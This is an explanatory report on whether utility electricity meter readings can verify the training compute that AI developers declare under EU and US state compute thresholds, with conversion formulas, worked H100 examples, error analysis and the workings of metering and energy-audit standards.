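# Metered Electricity as a Measure of AI Training Compute

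## Training compute, electricity and why regulators want an outside measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Laws in the European Union and several US states require developers whose models pass a set number of operations to notify the authorities, publish safety documents or report incidents, depending on the place. In practice, the developer also supplies the number. However, training uses a great deal of electricity, which utility companies meter mainly for billing. A regulator might therefore be able to check the developer's figure against a meter reading, if electricity use follows the number of operations closely enough.

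### What happens in a training run

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The parameters start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, a computer uses the current parameters to predict each next word or part of a word in passages of text, then measures how far the predictions are from the real text. It calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves all of them slightly, and goes on to the next passages. One such cycle is called a training step. A large training run repeats this step many thousands of times on thousands of chips working in parallel.

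Before the run begins, the developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, which are distinct from the parameters that training finds. Batch size is the number of examples processed in one step. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment at each step. If it is too small, progress is slow, and if it is too large, the error can bounce around or grow. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. With a million examples and a batch size of 1,000, an epoch takes 1,000 steps, and three epochs take 3,000.

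Most of the work in a step is adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. One such addition or multiplication is one FLOP. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a chip can work. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, while 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that the training computation achieves. At an MFU of 40%, the 10,000 chips would need about 29 days.

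Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. Much bigger runs have become common. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

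### Power, energy and the meter

Electricity is also measured both as a rate and as a total. A kilowatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine draws electricity. A kilowatt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to 3.6 million joules. A machine that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour, and a server that draws 10 kilowatts all day uses 240 kilowatt-hours.

Kilowatts thus correspond to FLOP/s and kilowatt-hours to FLOP. The distinction matters when inferring total operations from public figures, because news reports about data centres usually give the size of the grid connection, which is a measure of power. That figure sets an upper limit on what a site could compute in a month, but does not show how much it did compute.

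Not all of a site's electricity reaches the computers. IT energy is what servers, storage and network equipment use, and the rest goes mainly to cooling and to losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity divided by its IT energy. If a building has a PUE of 1.2, then 120 kilowatt-hours at the main meter correspond to 100 at the machines. An outsider who reads only the main meter has to know or estimate the PUE to calculate the IT energy.

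### The compute thresholds and what they trigger

The compute threshold that has drawn most attention is in the EU's AI Act. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore counts as posing systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider, the company that places it on the market, then has to notify the Commission, carry out model evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that never reached the threshold.

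The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, in their "indicative criterion" for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the category. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. The guidelines do not bind providers, and they allow that a model may meet the criterion without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it. Electricity records could help check how much compute a model took to train, but not what it can generate.

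Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the act, notes that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that developers of these models with more than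 $500 million in annual revenue must also disclose how they govern the models' risks, and that the definitions are due for annual updates.

Under amendments signed in March 2026, New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every frontier developer will have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a risk framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts the fines for failing to report, or for inaccurate information, at $1 million for an initial violation and up to $3 million afterwards. The New York State Senate's bill text defines a developer to include anyone who has begun training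 and "intends to use" that much computing power, so the duty can arise before a developer reaches the threshold.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law with a training compute threshold, again set at 10^26 operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights one new requirement, a yearly independent third-party audit of the developer's compliance. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

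These numbers could change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models looked set to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update. However, a review of the threshold seems to be among the Commission's priorities for the year, judging by LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

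### Who supplies the number

Under the AI Act, providers report their own training compute. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will, and requires the provider to include evidence of this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), that evidence consists of a compute estimate and an explanation of the method behind it. The first estimate may well be a forecast. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page reproduces the legislators' reasoning that a provider can know early how much compute a run will use, because large training runs need considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. A meter cannot replace such a forecast, because it could only confirm or contradict the figure once the run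 was under way or over.

The Commission chose compute partly because the number is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". It is much harder for anyone else to estimate. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among the makers of the new reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or the allocation of compute. They also found no standard method for measuring training compute across different designs. Honest developers can therefore disagree about a figure, and a developer whose run is near a threshold has a financial reason to choose the lower estimate for each doubtful item.

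Erben and colleagues divide the regulator's problem into checking the amounts that developers declare and finding the runs that they do not declare. For declared runs, they propose that a provider report two estimates, one from the hardware (how many chips, for how long, at what utilization) and one from the model's design and data, so that the regulator can see whether they agree. This would catch mistakes and careless understatement, but both sets of inputs come from the same company, so a developer intent on deceiving the regulator could make them agree. They also suggest using cloud companies' records of their customers' workloads, which would help only where the developer rents its computers and might need new legislation. For undeclared runs, they list identity checks on cloud customers, a register of large computing clusters, inference from a model's test scores and protection for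 whistleblowers. Electricity is not on the list in their summary. They expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without additional legal frameworks or international agreements.

The Illinois audits could eventually let an outsider check developers' compute figures, but the audit duty applies only to developers whose models exceed 10^26 operations. A developer that understated its compute to below that threshold would appear to have no duty to hire an auditor.

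### What a verifiable proxy must do

Regulators already use compute as a proxy for how capable and potentially dangerous a model is. Erben and colleagues think that link has weakened as developers put more effort into the stages after the main training run. Electricity would be a proxy for compute, and so one step further removed from capability and danger. Whether a meter can show that someone has crossed 10^25 FLOP depends on the physics of computers, unlike the separate question of whether that threshold is sensible. A measure used to check declared compute has to pass four tests.

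An outside measure of training compute must rise with the amount of compute actually used. Electricity use should therefore rise and fall with the number of operations, across the range of hardware and settings that developers use. If a developer could double its compute without using more electricity, regulators could not use its meter readings as evidence of how much compute it used.

An outside measure must also convert into FLOP with a known error, though the error need not be small for every purpose. Suppose that a conversion from kilowatt-hours could be wrong by a factor of two either way. A reading that converts to 10^25 FLOP would then be consistent with anything from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, so it could not show whether the EU presumption applies. A reading that converts to 10^26 would put the run above the EU threshold even after allowing for the error, and the measure could still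 detect that a developer had declared only a tenth of its real compute. If the size of the error is unknown, even a large discrepancy is hard to interpret, because the developer can attribute it to the conversion.

The measurement must also be outside the control of the operator, the party that runs the computers. Electricity is attractive for this purpose because the utility company owns the main meter and has its own interest in an accurate reading. The advantage is smaller inside the building, where the operator usually owns the meters on individual rooms and racks. A site that generates some of its own power may also use electricity that never passes through the utility's meter.

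Finally, the measurement must be tied to one training run, because the laws set their thresholds per model. Ten models at 10^24 FLOP each would use roughly as much electricity as one model at 10^25, if the hardware and efficiency were the same, yet none of the ten would reach the threshold for the EU presumption. Some of the building's electricity may also go to answering users' queries or running failed experiments. The compute for one model can also be spread across times and places. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training, and these stages can happen weeks later on different machines. A verifier, the outside party checking the declaration, would have to find and add up the compute from every stage.

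The alternatives in Erben and colleagues' list also have weaknesses on these tests. Public benchmark scores belong to a single model and are largely outside the developer's control, but the amount of compute a given score implies changes whenever someone finds a more efficient training method. A register of clusters shows who could have carried out a large run, but not who did. Electricity looks strongest on independence, at least at the main meter, and weakest on assignment to a single run. Judging it on the other two tests requires measurements, particularly of how the developer's choice of settings affects the relation between energy and compute.

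### Two ways for a setting to change energy use

Research papers and engineering guides often state that hyperparameters change the energy use of training. The energy that the chips consume is the number of operations multiplied by the average energy per operation, and a hyperparameter can change either factor. The statement is therefore ambiguous, and its two readings have opposite consequences for a regulator.

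A developer that trains for six epochs instead of three performs about twice as many operations and, on the same machines, uses about twice as much electricity. The ratio of operations to electricity stays about the same, so the meter records the real increase in training compute, as a regulator would want.

If a developer picks a batch size too small to keep the chips busy, the number of operations per example hardly changes, but the chips spend more time waiting and draw power while they wait. Processing the same examples then takes longer and uses more electricity for the same FLOP, so a verifier who applied a standard conversion would overestimate the compute. If the developer tuned its batch size unusually well, the verifier would underestimate the compute. That error is more worrying, because a run above the threshold could appear to be below it.

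Some settings are harder to classify. The learning rate has almost no effect on the arithmetic in each step, but it affects how many steps the model needs to reach a given quality. It can therefore change the total number of operations if the developer trains to a target quality, but it would barely change the metered electricity if the number of steps is fixed. Batch size can act in both ways at once, since it also influences how many examples the model needs. To answer the regulator's question, an experiment that compares kilowatt-hours before and after a change of settings therefore has to report the number of operations as well.

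## Converting kilowatt-hours into floating-point operations

To estimate training compute from a meter reading, a verifier must subtract the energy that did not go to the training run and multiply the rest by the number of operations the hardware performs per joule. The arithmetic is simple, but operations per joule is hard to determine because it depends on how efficiently the developer ran the job, which the utility's meter does not record.

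### The formula

Dividing the metered energy by the PUE gives the IT energy, and multiplying that by the run's share leaves out whatever the site used for other work. Multiplying again by operations per joule, the training FLOP obtained for each joule of electricity, gives the compute:

training compute = (metered energy ÷ PUE) × run's share of IT energy × operations per joule

operations per joule = (peak FLOP/s × MFU) ÷ power

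Power is in watts, or joules per second, so the seconds cancel and leave FLOP per joule.

This calculation is a variant of the hardware-based estimate in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines. Dividing energy by the average power of a chip gives chip-hours, so the meter reading replaces the developer's log of how many chips ran for how long. The verifier still needs a figure for MFU, which has to come from the developer or from experience with similar runs.

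### A worked example with H100 chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and the page notes that the rate without it is half. A verifier who mistakenly used the larger figure with the same MFU would double the estimate of compute.

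Eight H100s in one server have a combined peak of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. An MFU of 40% is a reasonable starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming higher, and *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports 41% for its best H100 configuration. At 40%, the server performs about 3.2 × 10^15 useful operations per second. It draws about 7.7 kW, based on the language-model training measurements analysed in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). Dividing the rate by the power gives 4.1 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, or about 1.5 × 10^18 per kilowatt-hour.

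At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours) of IT energy. With an assumed PUE of 1.2, the main meter would record 8.1 GWh. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to 81 GWh on the same assumptions.

If MFU were 30% and the power stayed the same, 10^25 FLOP would need about 9.0 GWh of IT energy, and at 50% it would need 5.4 GWh. A meter reading of 8.1 GWh could therefore correspond to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% MFU or 1.25 × 10^25 at 50%, and the EU presumption of systemic risk applies only in the second case. The reading still sets an upper limit on the compute, because MFU cannot exceed 100%. On this hardware, at this power and precision, a run that used less than 2.7 GWh of IT energy could not have reached 10^25 FLOP.

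PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a developer trains a small model for 370,000 H100-hours and calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This implies an MFU of about 49%. At 7.7 kW per server, those hours would use 356 megawatt-hours. A verifier who assumed an MFU of 40% would convert that energy to 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a fifth too low.

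Using the server's rated power of 10.2 kW instead of the measured 7.7 kW would also make the estimates of operations per joule and total compute about 25% too low. When electricity use is estimated from hardware, rated power makes the result too high. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical site training on 20,000 H100s for 90 days would use 49 GWh, against 68 GWh if every server drew its rated power. At 40% MFU, such a cluster would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU threshold but under the American one.

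### Why equal compute can use unequal electricity

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the energy of a training step by multiplying the amount of each kind of work the chip does by the energy used per unit of that work. It then adds the chip's static power, which the chip draws whatever it is doing, multiplied by the duration of the step. Training compute counts only part of this work, so two runs with the same compute can use different amounts of energy if they move different amounts of data or take different lengths of time.

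Static power matters because a slower run draws it for longer. Newkirk and colleagues use an idle draw of about 1.8 kW for an eight-chip H100 server, nearly a quarter of its draw in training. A chip waiting in the middle of a run can draw much more power than an idle one. Fernandez and colleagues kept the work per chip constant while increasing the number of H100s from 128 to 2,048. Each chip's throughput fell by 37%, because it spent more time waiting for data from the others, but its average power fell only from 658 to 620 watts. Operations per joule therefore dropped by a third.

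Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, found a similar pattern on single chips. Across almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of chip, power rose roughly linearly with MFU, but from a high starting point. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts to a draw of a few hundred watts. The worked example therefore somewhat exaggerates the effect of MFU, because it holds power fixed even though a less busy chip draws a little less.

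The result also matters for carbon accounting, which converts operations into energy. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming et al., 2026) estimates the emissions of thousands of open models from their training compute. Its main derivation multiplies power by utilization and divides running time by it, so utilization cancels out. That would be right only if power draw were proportional to utilization. The measurements instead support the formula in the paper's appendix, which keeps utilization.

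The verifier cannot assume one average power for all workloads, even on identical hardware. In the A100 figures that Karfakis and colleagues use, fetching one byte from the chip's main memory takes as much energy as about 150 of the matrix operations that make up most of training, and an operation outside the matrix units takes roughly 18 times as much as one inside. Their measured A100 runs include both training and the use of finished models. Some runs whose durations were within 10% of each other differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per chip.

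A chip's peak rate can be higher for numbers stored in fewer bits, which are less precise. The H100's peak for 8-bit numbers is twice its peak for 16-bit numbers. California's law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If MFU and power stayed the same, 10^25 operations in 8-bit form would need 3.4 GWh of IT energy, half as much as in 16-bit form. The actual reduction is likely to be smaller, because faster arithmetic leaves chips waiting longer for data and developers usually keep some steps at higher precision.

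Newer chips generally do more per joule, but the gain is smaller than their specifications suggest. The H100's peak rate is more than three times the A100's. With the best configuration for each, Fernandez and colleagues measured an MFU of 60% on the A100 and 41% on the H100, because memory and network speeds had not kept up with arithmetic. At those MFUs, and at the average draws Wang and colleagues assume (400 watts for the A100 and 600 for the H100), the H100 would perform about 1.4 times as many operations per joule, compared with 2.1 times at peak rates. Wang and colleagues estimated a larger gain from a regression, in which emissions were about 56% lower on H100-type chips at equal compute and grid mix, or 2.3 times as much compute per unit of emissions. Their emissions figures partly depend on assumed power, so the direct measurements seem the better guide for large training runs.

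Power use per unit of compute has continued to fall since the H100. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a liquid-cooled server with Nvidia's later GB200 chips draws about 0.66 kW for the peak compute of one H100, roughly half of what an H100 and its share of the server draw. A verifier who applied an H100 conversion to a GB200 site could miss half of its compute.

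### What each hyperparameter changes

Training compute for most language models is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

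The number of tokens includes repeats, so it equals the dataset size times the number of epochs, or the number of steps times the tokens per step. If the developer in this example trained for a second epoch, compute would double to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the EU's criterion for general-purpose models. IT energy on the H100 servers above would also double, from about 51 to 102 megawatt-hours. Doubling the parameter count would have much the same effect.

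| Setting | Effect on training operations | Effect on operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Proportional | Almost none |
| Number of parameters | Proportional | Some, through the way chips share the model |
| Length of each training text | Adds operations, steeply for long texts | Can raise it on many chips |
| Batch size per chip | None for a fixed number of tokens | Large when the batch is small |
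| Number precision | None | Up to about double from 16-bit to 8-bit |
| Parallel layout | None | Often tens of per cent |
| Recomputing intermediate results | None in the usual count, though the chips do more | Lowers it |
| Learning rate | None for a fixed number of steps | None |

The formula leaves out some of the work on long texts. Transformer models, the usual design for language models, compare each token with the others in the same text, which adds 12 × layers × width × text length operations per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that adds about 8% for texts of 4,096 tokens and almost 250% for texts of 131,072 tokens. These operations use electricity, so they would add to a meter reading even though the formula omits them.

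Batch size per chip has the largest effect in laboratory tests. When Enskat and Wiesner raised it from 1 to 128 examples on an A100, MFU rose from 0.4% to 28% while power rose only from 189 to 307 watts, so operations per joule increased about fortyfold. No developer would pay for a large run at a batch size of 1, and the differences between sensible settings are far smaller. But even a reasonable total batch can provide too little work per chip if it is spread over too many chips. When Fernandez and colleagues held the total at 32 examples and spread it over more servers, MFU fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32. Go (2025) reports in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* that, beyond a certain point, increasing the work per chip causes bursts of high power and makes overheating chips slow down.

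Parallel layout is the way a developer divides the model and data among chips. In the largest test by Fernandez and colleagues, on 2,048 H100s, splitting each layer's calculations between small groups of chips raised throughput by 53% but raised power by only 30 watts per chip, from a base of about 620 watts. That is about 45% more operations per joule for the same model. Poor job placement can cause a similar loss. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, training can be two to three times slower when a scheduler scatters a job at random across a 512-chip cluster. Developers have a strong commercial reason to fix such problems, so an experienced developer will tend to get more compute from a kilowatt-hour than the average a verifier uses.

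Some design choices change both the number of operations and the energy used per operation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. However, chips training these models spend more time sending tokens to one another. Wang and colleagues cite a measurement by Meta in which A100s achieved 160 trillion FLOP/s each on an ordinary model and 115 trillion on a mixture-of-experts model, and they add 50% to their estimates for mixture-of-experts models. A verifier who ignored this lower throughput would overestimate the compute of a mixture-of-experts run.

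To save memory, developers can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole prediction pass raises the usual count of six operations per parameter and token to eight, so the chips do a third more work for the same model. MFU excludes the repeated operations by convention, but the chips still use electricity to perform them. Whether recomputation makes an estimate based on metered electricity wrong therefore depends on whether the legal count includes all the operations the chips performed or only those the model needed.

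The formula does not include the learning rate, and neither does the more detailed version that Newkirk and colleagues use, which covers batch size, text length, layers, width and vocabulary. The learning rate affects the amount of compute only when a developer trains to a set quality, as in one of their benchmarks, which trains an image classifier until it reaches 75.9% accuracy. A better learning rate would then reduce both compute and electricity, so the conversion between them would not change.

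### How the errors combine

Each input to the conversion has some error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to square the relative errors, add them and take the square root. Wang and colleagues do this for their emissions estimates. They put the typical error at 10–25% for utilization, 5–10% for a chip's average power, and 10–20% for running time lost to restarts, debugging and system delays. These ranges are judgements about typical cases, but they fit the measurements above reasonably well.

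When a verifier converts electricity into compute, the lost running time belongs in the run's share of IT energy. The three errors then combine to between 15% and 34%. Including the 8% error from an uncertainty of 0.1 in a PUE of 1.2 raises the total only to between 17% and 35%. The meter's error is negligible by comparison, at half a per cent or less in the common classes of billing meter that Parshall describes. The upper figure of 35% is close to the 30% margin that the EU guidelines allow in a provider's own estimate.

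Utilization accounts for more than half of the squared error at the wide end of these ranges. Knowing the servers' power exactly would reduce the combined figure for the three errors only from 34% to 32%, while narrowing the error in MFU from 25% to 10% would reduce it to 24%. Wang and colleagues attribute 66% of the uncertainty in their own estimates to the compute figure and 27% to hardware, running time and PUE, but those shares follow almost directly from the errors of 30% and 20% that they assumed. A verifier is trying to find the compute, so only the hardware term remains of these two sources of error.

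The combined figure may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues tested their method on models for which they had good data. They hid the detailed hardware and running time, kept the compute and chip family, and estimated the emissions again. Half of the estimates were off by more than 57%. Bad disclosures probably explain some of this, and an inspector with access to the site would know more about the hardware than Wang and colleagues did.

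The errors might also not be independent. Power rises a little with MFU, so errors in the two partly cancel in the ratio, which helps the verifier. Errors from the operator's deliberate choices do not cancel. If a run had an MFU 25% above the verifier's assumption, drew 10% less power than assumed, and put 20% more of its energy into completed training steps, its true compute would be 67% above the estimate.

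Knowing more about the settings can greatly reduce the error. Enskat and Wiesner's prediction of a chip's power from its MFU was off by around 10% on average when they fitted one line per type of chip, and by about 1% when they fitted each precision and batch size separately. Karfakis and colleagues used details of the workload and its layout to predict the energy of training runs on up to eight A100s to within 3% on average. But the operator supplies those details. An operator that declared 16-bit training and used 8-bit could do up to twice the declared compute with the same electricity, a larger discrepancy than any of the ordinary errors in the table of inputs would explain.

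There is no typical error for the run's share of IT energy, because the share depends on what else the site does. It may be close to 100% in a building used only to train one model. If a third of the IT energy went to answering queries and the verifier attributed all the IT energy to training, the estimate would be 50% too high.

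## How electricity is metered and audited in industry

Utilities can measure the electricity entering a factory or data centre with an error well below 1%, and energy auditors have standard methods for relating it to the site's output. A compute verifier could use the same instruments almost unchanged. The audit methods are harder to adapt because they usually calculate efficiency from a known output, which a compute verifier doesn't have. The verifier has to estimate the output by assuming an efficiency.

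### From the cable to the billing meter

The example run of 10^25 FLOP used 8.1 GWh at the main meter over 29 days on 10,000 H100s, an average draw of about 11.6 megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts). A utility might supply such a site at 33,000 volts, with about 200 amps in each of three cables. A billing meter cannot take that voltage and current directly, so the utility installs instrument transformers, which produce scaled-down copies of both. A current transformer with a ratio of 400 to 5 turns 200 amps into 2.5 amps, and a voltage transformer turns 33,000 volts into 110 volts.

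An electronic meter samples these small signals many times a second, multiplies the voltage by the current at each instant and adds up the results to get energy. In this example the meter measures only about 480 watts. The meter or the billing software then multiplies by 24,000 (80 for the current and 300 for the voltage) to get the site's actual use. The whole training run would register at the meter's terminals as about 338 kilowatt-hours.

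Each instrument has an accuracy class, which is roughly its largest permitted error in per cent. Under IEC 61869, the international standard for instrument transformers, a class 0.2S current transformer may be wrong by up to 0.2% between 20% and 120% of its rated current. At 1% of rated current the limit is 0.75%, so a transformer sized for a full data centre is less accurate while the building is nearly empty. The electronic meters used with these transformers have classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S under IEC 62053-22, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 under its American counterpart, ANSI C12.20. The limits apply under test conditions, and an unusual temperature or a distorted current can add a little more error.

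Transformers also shift the timing of the current slightly relative to the voltage. This causes the most metering error at sites with large motors, where current lags well behind voltage. Modern server power supplies keep the two nearly in phase, so the error is typically 0.1% or less.

| Stage | Common class | Error limit in normal use | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current transformer | 0.2S or 0.5S | 0.2% or 0.5% | Utility or grid company |
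| Voltage transformer | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.2% or 0.5% | Utility or grid company |
| Billing meter | 0.2S or 0.5S | 0.2% or 0.5% | Utility or grid company |
| Submeter for a room or machine | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5% or 1%, plus its own transformers | Operator |

If all three instruments at the main connection are in the 0.2% classes and their errors are independent, the combined error is about 0.35%. If all three err by their full limits in the same direction, it is 0.6%. With 0.5% instruments, the figures are 0.9% and 1.5%. An error of 0.35% on the example run is 28 megawatt-hours, or about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The conversion from energy to compute has an error between 17% and 35%, which is 50 to 100 times as large, so a verifier would gain almost nothing from a better billing meter.

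The meter also stores how much energy the site used in each recording interval, commonly 15 minutes in the United States and much of Europe and 30 minutes in Britain. A 29-day run would span about 2,800 quarter-hour intervals. A verifier could use these readings to see roughly when a large run began and ended, and to subtract the site's normal energy use before the run. A monthly bill would combine the run's energy with everything else the site used that month. Neither record would show individual training steps, which last seconds.

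### Calibration, seals and large errors

Before a meter goes into service, a laboratory checks it against a more accurate instrument, which another laboratory has checked against a better one, and so on up to a national measurement institute. Technicians can repeat the check on site with a portable reference meter. They test the current and voltage transformers much less often because these sit on high-voltage equipment, and the factory's test certificate may be the only evidence of the transformers' accuracy.

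Installation mistakes can cause much larger errors than any accuracy class allows. Many current transformers offer several ratios. If a technician wires one at 400 to 5 but the billing system is set to 300 to 5, every reading is 25% too low, and a run of 10^25 FLOP looks like one of 7.5 × 10^24. If the meter loses the current signal from one of the three cables, it misses about a third of the energy. A second, independent measurement catches both faults. Britain's electricity market rules require large connections to have a check meter that records the same supply as the main meter.

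Seals guard against deliberate interference. A seal is a numbered tag or wire that someone must break to open the meter's cover, terminals or test switches. Many meters also log the time when a cover opens or a voltage disappears. But a seal on the meter doesn't prevent or reveal a cable that branches off upstream of the current transformers. Utilities look for these connections in other ways, such as comparing the energy sent down a line with the total recorded by the customers' meters.

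A utility loses money when a meter reads low, so it has a reason to watch for low readings, but this doesn't help a verifier if the operator generates its own electricity. The verifier could then estimate the output by multiplying the gas supplier's readings by the generators' efficiency, though the operator would probably supply the efficiency figure. An electricity meter on the generators is better evidence if an outsider has sealed it.

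### Submeters and the measurement of PUE

Submeters inside the building measure the electricity delivered to individual circuits. An electrician can often clamp a split-core current transformer around a cable without switching off the power, but it is usually less accurate than a permanent one. Even a 2% error would be small compared with the uncertainty in operations per joule. The greater difficulty is that the submeters are not independent of the operator, who buys them, decides which circuits they cover, and keeps the records.

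PUE depends on two of these measurements, total energy and IT energy. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs data-centre reporting, operators measure total energy where each supply enters the site, including any secondary supply and back-up generation. They measure IT energy at every uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running during a power cut. If a site has no UPS, they can measure at the power distribution units closer to the servers, or at another point they specify. The PUE covers a calendar year.

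A site's PUE depends on where the energy used by its IT equipment is measured. Suppose a site uses 120 units of energy, of which 100 pass through the UPS and 97 reach the servers. Its PUE is 1.20 measured at the UPS and 1.24 measured at the servers. Either is usable, but a verifier who uses the first to estimate IT energy, then multiplies by operations per joule measured at the server, will overestimate the compute by 3%. The regulation requires operators to keep a record of measurement points and devices for at least ten years, so an inspector with access to it could correct for the difference.

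An annual PUE can also be wrong for a run that lasts a month. Cooling takes more energy in hot weather, and some of a building's overhead stays the same however busy the servers are. A site whose overhead is 2 MW plus a tenth of its IT power has a PUE of 1.20 at 20 MW of IT load and 1.30 at 10 MW. If the site ran half empty for most of the year and filled up for one large run, using the annual figure would underestimate that run's IT energy.

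PUE does not measure how efficiently servers use electricity, and it can get worse when they use less, because their fans count as IT equipment. Suppose a site with 100 units of IT energy and 20 of overhead replaces fans that use 10 units with liquid cooling whose pumps, outside the servers, use 2. Total energy falls from 120 to 112, but IT energy falls to 90, so PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.24. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute criticised the EU's draft rating scheme for leaving out the efficiency of IT infrastructure. This is a large omission for a compute verifier, since the energy used per operation varies far more than PUE does.

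The rating scheme could still help with the smaller problem. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, sorts data centres into seven classes, from A (a PUE of 1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9). A verifier who knew only that a site was in class B (1.15 to 1.25) could use 1.20 and be wrong by about 4% at most. For class E (1.5 to 1.7), using 1.6 would limit the error to about 6%. These figures assume that the operator measured PUE correctly and that the annual average applied during the training run.

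### Energy management and energy audits

Many companies also track energy for their own reasons under ISO 50001, the international standard for energy management systems. Managers set an energy policy, identify the equipment that uses the most energy, and choose performance indicators such as kilowatt-hours per tonne. They record a baseline, set targets, and check regularly whether performance has improved. Performance on such an indicator can improve while total energy use rises, if output rises faster.

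A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, whose auditors normally visit every year and repeat the full assessment every third year. They interview staff and sample records to check whether the company runs its system as the standard requires. The company does not have to reach a minimum efficiency, and the auditors do not certify a particular total of kilowatt-hours.

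An energy audit examines how a site uses energy. ISO's *Energy audits* (2025), the current edition of the ISO 50002 standard, covers how to plan, carry out and report an audit, and how to judge the auditor's competence. The auditor and the client first agree on the audit's boundary and level of detail. The auditor then collects bills, interval data and equipment lists, decides what else to measure, visits the site, and works out which processes use the energy. The report lists possible energy savings and the cost of each.

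The European equivalent is EN 16247-1, *Energy audits*, published by CEN and CENELEC. It includes examples of different levels of audit and guidance on sampling, so an auditor does not have to examine every machine or building. Sampling is sensible for finding typical waste, but a sample of similar server halls would be much weaker evidence that none of the others held an undeclared training run.

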